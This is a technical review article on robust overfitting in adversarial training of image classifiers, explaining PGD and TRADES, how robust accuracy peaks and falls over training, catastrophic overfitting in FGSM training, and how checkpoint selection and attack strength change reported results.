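# Robust overfitting and checkpoint selection in comparisons of adversarial training methods

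## Adversarial training and the choice of a saved model

Adversarial training makes a neural network classifier harder to fool. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail when an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the network is attacked throughout its training and learns from the altered images, either alongside the originals or in place of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work builds on. Researchers have since proposed many variants, which they usually judge by the percentage of unseen images that the trained network still labels correctly under attack.

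That percentage is measured on one copy of the network, saved at one point in a long training run. The percentage usually peaks partway through the run and then falls, a pattern that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. A method's score therefore depends partly on which copy its developers chose to test.

### The min-max objective

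Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is small on the training images. Adversarial training asks for more: the loss should be small even on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit. For a finite set of training images the problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

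Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss $\ell$ is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The attacker's change to the image is $\delta$, a list of the same length as the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in that list. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

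The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the same problem with an average, instead of the sum, over all images that might occur. The formulation is attractive because if the objective were close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network. But finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*), so in practice everyone approximates it.

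### Projected gradient descent

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change within the limit and improves it in small steps:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \ell$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD keeps only its sign and moves each value by the full step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The clip then returns any entry that has left the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ to the nearer end of it. (This return is the "projection" in the name. The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the more natural word.)

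Most of this work uses the CIFAR-10 image collection, commonly with a limit of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker moves each value by 2 at a time and must keep it within 8 of its original value. A pixel value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the loss rises with brightness, the first two steps take it to 125 and 127. The third would take it to 129, so the clip cuts it back to 128. Ten steps can cover a distance of 20, more than the 16 between the two ends of the range, so the search can reach either end from any starting point.

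PGD training repeats this attack inside every update of the weights. For each batch of images, the weights stay fixed while PGD runs its ten steps. The training algorithm then makes one ordinary update on the altered images with their correct labels, and discards the alterations. The next time an image is used, the weights have changed and the attack starts afresh. The repeated attacks take time, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

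Experiments by Mądry and colleagues bear on whether a ten-step search approximates the true maximum well enough. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their training used seven steps rather than ten.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

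Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The choice of attack matters because an attack can fail to find changes that would cause a misclassification, and weaker attacks miss more of them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows how loose the bound can be. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, but it scored 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps (PGD-7), and 45.8% under PGD-20. The name "PGD-20" also covers attacks with different step sizes. Zhang and colleagues list what appears to be the same network, with the same clean accuracy, at 47.04% under twenty steps of 0.003, less than half the step size Mądry and colleagues used. Settings that results tables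 seldom include can therefore change the measured accuracy by about a point.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a common test to remove this freedom. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The table gives their results for a network released by Rice and colleagues.

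| Attack | How it searches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls | 57.00% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | The same search with a different loss, aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn | 53.43% |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 53.83% |
| Square Attack | Random search on the network's output scores, without gradients | 61.37% |
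| AutoAttack | Worst result for each image over all four | 53.42% |

Rice and colleagues had reported 58% for this network, so the stronger test lowered the figure by more than four points. Most of that drop comes from the change of loss in the second row. If a network's raw outputs are very large, the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The replacement loss depends only on the relative sizes of the outputs, so scaling them up does not weaken the attack.

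For some defences the correction was far larger. Across 49 networks from published papers, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but one case, and by more than ten points in 13. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack also changed rankings. A method by Kim and Wang had a reported robust accuracy of 57.23%, about ten points above the 47.04% reported for Mądry and colleagues' network, but under AutoAttack it scored 34.22%, about ten points below that network's 44.04%. Gowal and colleagues warn for this reason that robust accuracies from different evaluation protocols "cannot be easily compared".

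However, AutoAttack requires too much computation for routine monitoring. It can take about 1,900 iterations of gradient-based search and another 5,000 queries on a single image, while PGD-10 takes ten steps. Gowal and colleagues monitored their training runs with PGD-40 and kept a stronger mixture of attacks for the final test. The attack used to pick a saved model therefore often differs from the one used to score it.

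### TRADES

Among the variants of adversarial training, the one that matters most here is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. They started from a simple decomposition. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the network misclassifies it even when unaltered, or because the network gets it right but a permitted change can tip it over. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

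$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Because this term does not include the label $y$, it penalises predictions that change under attack whether or not the original predictions were correct. PGD training has no separate clean term, so its network learns only from the altered images.

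The coefficient $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it $1/\lambda$) sets how heavily TRADES penalizes predictions that change when the input is slightly perturbed. With $\beta = 1$, their CIFAR-10 network reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With $\beta = 6$, clean accuracy dropped to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. The latter is more than nine points above the 47.04% they list for PGD training under the same attack, and this lead made TRADES a standard point of comparison for later methods.

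### Images, networks and the three data sets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which gives an attacker 3,072 values to change. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images from each class. One percentage point of test accuracy is therefore 100 images.

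Researchers fit a network's weights on the training set and use the test set to estimate how well the finished network will do on new images. To choose among several trained models without using the test images, they need a third set, the validation set. CIFAR-10 does not include one, so they have to take it from the training images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images, leaving 49,000 for training, and Gowal and colleagues used 1,024. In many comparisons, researchers have instead used the test set to choose a model.

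Two families of network recur in these comparisons. The smaller is the pre-activation ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. In a residual network, shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. Wide ResNets are residual networks with many more channels in each layer. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and about 36 million weights. Zhang and colleagues used the somewhat deeper WRN-34-10. Rice and colleagues estimate that a Wide ResNet scores about 3.5 points higher in robust accuracy than a ResNet-18 under otherwise similar training, so a fair comparison of two methods has to use the same network for both.

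### A standard run and its checkpoints

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or roughly 78,000 weight updates. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, began at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The large early updates move the weights quickly but keep them from settling. After each cut, the network can fit the training images more closely, and accuracy often changes abruptly within an epoch or two. Gowal and colleagues used the same schedule for their basic runs, but Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs.

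A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. A 200-epoch run that saves one after every epoch produces 200 checkpoints, each a complete classifier that researchers could test or publish. The final checkpoint is the one saved at the end of the planned schedule. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy in the run, measured on a specified set of images against a specified attack. Keeping an earlier checkpoint because it scored well is a form of early stopping, even if training continued for all 200 epochs.

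In ordinary training, saving the best checkpoint instead of the last one would barely change the reported result. Large networks can fit their training images perfectly without doing worse on new ones, and common practice is to train for as long as possible. Many researchers save the best checkpoint out of habit, but Rice and colleagues observe that performance on test data tends to improve gradually through the run, so the best checkpoint usually comes from the end of training anyway.

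In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually declines after its peak, so two papers can publish different scores for the same run depending on which checkpoints they use. One paper may report the final checkpoint, and another an average over the last few epochs. A third may stop at an epoch fixed in advance, or search all 200 checkpoints for the highest score, on validation images or on the test images themselves.

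## How robust accuracy peaks and then falls during training

The decline is easiest to see in a single run. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a WRN-28-10 network and the 200-epoch schedule described above. They both trained and tested the network with PGD-10 at a limit of 8/255.

Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. The learning rate then dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, and soon afterwards robust accuracy on the test images jumped to its peak of 56.8%. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. That is a drop of 8.2 points from the peak, or about 820 of the 10,000 test images.

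Robust accuracy kept rising on the training images while it fell on new ones. The two measurements used the same network and attack and differed only in the images, so the network was fitting its training images in a way that did not generalize. If robust accuracy had fallen on both sets, the more likely cause would have been the training procedure itself, such as a learning rate too large for the weights to converge.

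Clean accuracy did not reveal the drop in robust accuracy either. Clean accuracy on the test images was 86.1% at the best checkpoint and averaged 86.6% at the end of training. A researcher who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would have seen both slowly improve and missed that robust accuracy fell by a seventh from its peak.

### The decline on four data sets

Rice and colleagues ran the same test on three more image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 has small images like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The $\ell_\infty$ limit used so far caps the change to each pixel value separately. They also tried an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so an attacker can alter a few pixel values a lot or many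 of them slightly.

The table converts their error rates to accuracies. All figures are percentages on test images, and the robust accuracies are under PGD.

| Data set | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap | Clean accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 |
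| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 ± 0.5 | 2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 ± 0.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 ± 0.1 | 5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 ± 8.9 | 22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ (see below) | 37.0 | 5.2 ± 1.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

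Robust accuracy fell in all eight runs, by very different amounts. The CIFAR-100 run under the $\ell_\infty$ limit lost fewer percentage points than the CIFAR-10 run under the same limit, but its peak was much lower, so the loss was nearly a quarter of its peak robust accuracy. The SVHN run under the $\ell_2$ limit lost almost none. Clean accuracy rose slightly in five runs and fell in the other three, so the small rise on CIFAR-10 is common but not universal.

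The "best" column gives the highest accuracy that any single epoch reached on the test images, while the "final" column gives a mean over five epochs. Because a maximum benefits from chance fluctuations that a mean smooths out, the gap would be slightly positive even for a run whose true robust accuracy had levelled off. This effect is modest on the smaller data sets, where the ± figures, which give the spread over those five epochs, are at most half a point. With that spread, the best of five equally good epochs would typically be only about half a point above their mean. That could account for a good part of the 1.2-point gap on SVHN but little of the 8.2-point gap on CIFAR-10. The ± figures don't measure how much the result would vary if the run were repeated with a different random seed.

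The ImageNet rows need more caution. Rice and colleagues continued training two publicly released ResNet-50 models at lower learning rates. They had logs showing at least 110 earlier epochs for the $\ell_2$ model but found none for the $\ell_\infty$ model, so they could not tell how long it had already been trained. The accuracies fluctuate so much that they averaged the published curves over ten epochs at a time, and the last five epochs of the $\ell_\infty$ run have a spread of almost nine points.

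In that run, the released model started at 33.6% robust accuracy, rose to 37.3% at its best epoch, and ended at an average of 14.5%. The loss is 22.8 points from the best epoch and 19.1 points from the starting point, which was not chosen for its score. The decline is therefore real, but it occurred when a released model was trained further, and the loss in an ordinary ImageNet run could be much smaller.

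The paper also gives inconsistent limits for the $\ell_2$ row, with 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in its main text and 3 in its appendix. The appendix describes an attack with seven steps of length 0.5, which makes sense for a limit of 3, but a single step would overshoot a limit of 76/255 (about 0.3). The appendix value is probably right, but the row should not be compared with other $\ell_2$ results until someone has checked the limit.

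In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) found the same decline on the smaller data sets with AutoAttack, a stronger test, so the decline is not peculiar to PGD-10. They trained pre-activation ResNet-18 networks with PGD. From the best checkpoint to the last, robust accuracy fell from 47.35% to 41.42% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.79% to 19.75% on CIFAR-100, but only from 17.20% to 15.40% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The drops on the two CIFAR sets are somewhat smaller than in Rice and colleagues' table. A smaller network may partly explain the difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 both groups used a pre-activation ResNet-18.

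### The learning-rate schedule

In the CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked right after the first learning-rate cut, so the abrupt cut might have caused the later decline. Rice and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 under five learning-rate schedules.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise (the standard one) | 0.1, then a tenfold cut at epoch 100 and another at epoch 150 | 200 |
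| Multiple decay | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then constant | 200 |
| Cyclic | A straight line from 0 up to 0.2, two-fifths of the way through, then back down to 0 | 200 |
| Cosine | A smooth curve from 0.1 down to 0 | 200 |

The four gentler schedules gave smoother curves, but robust accuracy still fell in all of them. They also peaked lower than the piecewise schedule, because its sudden cut in the learning rate produces a sharp gain. A gradual reduction spreads that gain out, and robust accuracy starts to fall before it reaches the same level. Most schedules peaked well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule peaked close to the end, when the learning rate was nearly back at zero, but overfitting had still kept it from improving further. Extending it to 300 epochs made both its best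 and final checkpoints worse.

Robust accuracy can decline without a cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained on SVHN with an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust accuracy began to fall before the first cut, after the ninth epoch in the $\ell_2$ run. They suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. Dong and colleagues saw the decline on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. These results are consistent with the view that fitting the training images more closely first raises robust accuracy on new images and then lowers it, and that a cut speeds up the fitting so that both effects occur within a few epochs.

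The size of the cut affects the height of the peak. Rice and colleagues varied the second learning rate of the piecewise schedule and left the first at 0.1:

| Learning rate after epoch 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy (ResNet-18, PGD-10, test images) | 50.7% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 54.0% |

The deeper the cut, the higher the peak, at least within this range. The other settings offered no such gain. Moving the cut forward to between epochs 60 and 90 gave peaks of 52.6% to 53.1%, and a higher initial rate of 0.5 lowered the peak to 49.0%. (The paper's text puts the improvement from tuning at 0.5 points, though its own results give 0.7.)

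An improvement of 0.7 points is 70 test images. It is also the best result from a dozen alternative settings, each scored by its highest epoch on the test set, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The steady trend across the five columns is more convincing than the difference between any two of them. For comparisons between methods, the whole range matters more than the gain, because changing only the learning rates gave the same network and training method peaks from 49.0% to 54.0%. All of these runs still overfitted after their peaks.

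### Network width and double descent

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths and found that greater width improves robust accuracy, even though a larger network can fit its training images more closely and might be expected to overfit more. At width 10, the usual choice, the best checkpoint had 56.8% robust accuracy and the final one 48.6%. At width 20, the largest their hardware could run, the best had 58.2% and the final one 51.2%. Doubling the width raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 points at the final one, but accuracy at width 20 still fell by 7.0 points after the best checkpoint.

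This bears on double descent. In classical statistics, test error falls as a model becomes more complex, then rises once the model can fit noise in its training data. With large neural networks, the error often falls again as the model grows past the point where it fits the training set perfectly. Researchers have seen the same pattern when they train a single network for longer, since longer training also lets it fit more. Double descent is the usual justification for very large networks and very long training runs.

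Adversarial training seems to follow this pattern as width increases, but not as training gets longer. As Rice and colleagues increased the width, the robust accuracy of the final checkpoint rose, dipped and rose again, with the second rise starting from a width of about 5. The networks at that width were still far from fitting all their attacked training images, so the second rise comes earlier than in ordinary training. More epochs made the results worse at every width. Rice and colleagues concluded that width and training time have separate effects, although both count as added complexity, and that double descent does not explain robust overfitting.

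Dong and colleagues disputed the second part of that conclusion. They kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer than usual. In their WRN-28-5 network, robust accuracy on test images fell at first but began to rise again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell without recovering, and in a small one it improved throughout. They argued that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time, and that Rice and colleagues stopped training too soon to see the rest.

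The two observations are compatible. The recovery begins at five times the length of a standard run and under a schedule that few people use, so a 200-epoch comparison still needs checkpoint selection. But the recovery does weaken the claim that training longer always hurts. The small network, also an exception, shows that robust accuracy declines only when a network has enough capacity to fit the attacked images closely.

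The dip in the width curve depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied inside each layer. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) repeats the width experiment with two such functions. The double descent appeared again with the common ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, but with SiLU, a smooth alternative, robust error on the test images kept falling as the networks grew wider. For very wide networks the difference disappeared, and the final ReLU networks did as well as the best SiLU ones.

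### The perturbation limit

The decline also depends on how much the attacker may change each image. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, using the standard piecewise learning-rate schedule. At 2/255, robust test accuracy fell only a little after its peak, and the drop grew with the limit. At 8/255, the best checkpoint came at epoch 108, eight epochs after the first learning-rate cut. With a limit of zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, and Dong and colleagues found no such decline in ordinary training on a subset of 5,000 images.

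Above 8/255 the trend in the gap reverses. Wei and colleagues report these accuracies for larger limits:

| Training limit | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Gap in points | Share of the best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

They take the shrinking gap to mean that very large limits reduce overfitting. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that the network loses about a tenth of its robust accuracy in each case. This suggests that the gap in points shrinks mainly because there is less accuracy to lose, though it is hard to say more with one pair of numbers per limit. The table does show that a small best-to-final gap does not by itself indicate a better method, since a network can have a small gap simply because its robust accuracy is low.

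### Short schedules that end at the peak

If robust accuracy peaks when the learning rate becomes small, a researcher can shorten the schedule so that training ends at about that point. Rice and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs less computation than PGD because it takes one large gradient step instead of several small ones. They first trained on FGSM examples for 200 epochs under the piecewise schedule. The best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 46.3% under PGD, and the final average was 40.2%. They then trained for only 50 epochs under a cyclic schedule with a maximum learning rate of 0.2. This run ended at 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint of the longer run, without a search for the best epoch.

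The approach depends on training for the right number of epochs. With too few, the network is still improving when the run stops, and with too many it overfits as before. Choosing the number of epochs by the final score on the test images is also a form of checkpoint selection, even though the reported result does come from the final checkpoint.

PGD training also benefits from a shorter schedule. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 with PGD-7 on a 40-epoch cyclic schedule. It reached 50.69% robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten random restarts, averaged over three random seeds. Mądry and colleagues' network, whose public training code runs for about 205 epochs, had reached 45.80% under the weaker PGD-20 attack.

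The short run's robust accuracy was thus almost five points higher, despite a smaller network and a stronger test. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.46% against 87.30%. An early checkpoint of a long run often also has higher robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy than the final one. Wong and colleagues changed the network, the schedule and the numerical precision together, so the comparison does not isolate how much of the gain comes from stopping near the peak. It does show that a final checkpoint can be close to the peak, as in a well-chosen 40-epoch cyclic run, rather than well past it, as is usual in a 200-epoch piecewise run.

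### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues focused mainly on speed. Training against single-step attacks takes much less compute, because FGSM needs only one gradient calculation to build each training example, while PGD-7 needs seven. But single-step training can fail in a way that is easy to confuse with robust overfitting.

In its plain form, FGSM starts from the unaltered image and moves every pixel value by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

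$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

When Wong and colleagues trained a network on such examples for 30 epochs, it ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a network that was reasonably robust to PGD loses all of that robustness, even on its training images, but stays robust to FGSM.

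Their explanation is that the training examples are too uniform. Plain FGSM changes each pixel value by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ (or by nothing, where the gradient is exactly zero), so the network never trains on the changes in between and can become robust only at those few values. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ rather than at either limit.

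A random starting point fills in the missing range. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the same method reached 46.06% robust accuracy, but with a step of 16/255 the collapse returned. When the limit is 8/255, a step that large moves every pixel value to one end of the allowed range wherever it started, so the random start no longer makes a difference.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded the collapse in much finer detail, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and measuring its robust accuracy on held-out validation images after every epoch. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Across three random seeds, the collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 of a planned 100.

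Pan then repeated the run and saved the weights every few dozen batches. Nearly all of the fall happened within 75 batches, a fraction of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, robust accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the direction of the FGSM step and the direction PGD found fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. From then on the training attack was harmless, and the network was in effect learning from clean images.

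A weak attack can miss the collapse. Under PGD-3 (three steps of 2/255), the collapsed network's measured robust accuracy rose to 86%. Anyone who used that attack to choose a checkpoint would have picked a network with almost no real robustness.

The contrast with robust overfitting shows up in three measurements:

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.2 points over roughly 100 epochs (Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | 44.5 points in one epoch (Pan, CIFAR-10) |
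| PGD accuracy on training images | Keeps rising | Collapses |
| Accuracy on new images under the training attack | Falls | Stays high |

Detecting a collapse and detecting robust overfitting require different checks. Wong and colleagues could detect a collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. They stopped training as soon as accuracy under this attack plunged, which left the plain FGSM run with 38.86% robust accuracy. Checks on training images can't reveal robust overfitting, because the network is still improving on those images.

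FGSM training can suffer from both a collapse and a gradual decline in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 200 epochs, the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually led to a collapse. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. A stronger training attack would not have prevented this decline, because it also occurs with PGD.

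Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse in robustness. The benchmark whose training protocol Pan followed keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Under that rule, plain FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack, against 44.33% for PGD training. A results table would show only this seven-point gap, but in Pan's runs FGSM training lost nearly all its robustness about a fifth of the way through. The rule also doesn't always work. In one run of another single-step method, Pan found that PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

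## Proposed explanations of the decline

Ordinary training and adversarial training with a very small perturbation limit show little or no decline, so an explanation has to account for why the decline appears with stronger attacks. It also has to account for why robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy barely drops, and why the fall so often follows a cut in the learning rate.

Researchers broadly agree that, late in training, the network fits details of its attacked training images that do not help on new ones. They disagree about which images or details cause the decline, and about why fitting them makes the network worse on new images instead of just bringing no further improvement.

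### Memorising hard images

A training label is normally one-hot, giving one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argued that this is too much certainty for some attacked images. An image of a cat that looks a little like a dog lies near the boundary between the two classes, and a permitted change can move it to or across the boundary. A sensible classifier would then be uncertain, but the one-hot label pushes the network towards certainty, which it can reach only by bending the boundary around that image. The network fits the easy images first and memorises the hard ones after the learning rate drops, and this memorisation lowers robust accuracy on new images.

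Adversarially trained networks can memorize their training images. When Dong, Xu and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, leaving no pattern to learn, a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images. PGD training failed to converge on random labels, which they traced to unstable gradients, but it reached almost 100% on the true labels. They also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), so which images are hard depends mostly on the data. These results do not show that fitting the hard images causes the decline.

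Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested whether hard training images cause the decline. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss over a whole run, then trained separate ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy declined as usual with the random images but did not decline with the easiest. The network trained on the hardest images learned almost nothing that worked on test images, even with longer training or a different optimiser. Some of these images are ambiguous or mislabelled. However, ordinary training on the 10,000 images that were hardest for it still produced a usable classifier, so the failure depends on the attack as well as the images.

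When Liu and colleagues trained on the full training set, the loss on the easiest tenth of the images fell early. The loss on the harder images fell fastest late in the run, while robust accuracy on the test images was dropping.

They also proved a result about the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. When a network fits its attacked training images well, the constant has a lower bound that grows with

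$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h(C,\epsilon)^2 - C$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable the labels of the training images are, a proxy for difficulty. $C$ is the training loss under attack, and $h$ measures how much the output must vary within the permitted changes. The bound rises as training lowers $C$. It is also higher for harder images and larger limits. A large constant allows an attack to succeed but does not guarantee that one will, so the theorem supports the account only indirectly. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly argues that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the limit grows.

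Hard images can also help training. When Dong, Xu and colleagues had two networks filter out suspect images for each other, the gap between best and final robust accuracy under PGD-10 shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 0.8, but the best robust accuracy also fell, from 52.6% to 51.3%.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

Dong, Liu and Shang (a different Dong) made the stronger claim that adversarial training introduces label noise into a clean data set. An attack changes the probabilities an ideal classifier would give to each class, but the altered image keeps its original label. If the attack lowers the ideal probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.9 on every cat image, the training set behaves as if a tenth of those labels were wrong. Because the attack affects every image, slight shifts can add up to a lot of noise.

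Their main theorem puts a floor under $p_e$, the fraction of wrong labels among $N$ attacked images. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The quantity $q$ is the average ideal probability of the assigned labels before any attack, so it is high when the clean images are unambiguous. $L$ limits how steeply the ideal probabilities change with the input, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ bound their curvature. When $\epsilon$ is small, the lower bound on noise rises with $\epsilon$ and falls as the data become clearer. When $\epsilon$ is larger, the squared term dominates and the lower bound drops, so the theorem does not show that noise keeps growing.

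The most informative experiment generated adversarial versions of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an already robust network, and then trained a new WRN-28-5 on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network overfitted markedly when the changes were limited to 16/255, but random Gaussian noise did not produce overfitting even at 80/255. The direction of the changes therefore matters more than their size, and overfitting can occur without an attack that adapts during training.

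Wrong labels also seem to harm robustness more than clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when labels were deliberately corrupted, error under attack rose sharply with the number of wrong labels, while clean error rose much more slowly. Early stopping limited the harm.

This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe the ideal probabilities. A person would usually still give an image its original label after a perturbation of 8/255, so researchers cannot directly count the labels that have become "wrong".

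### Images with small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left out images according to their current loss. Leaving out small-loss images from the start removed the decline, but leaving out large-loss images at epoch 100, just before the decline normally begins, did not. If memorising hard images were the whole explanation, leaving out the large-loss images should also have removed the decline.

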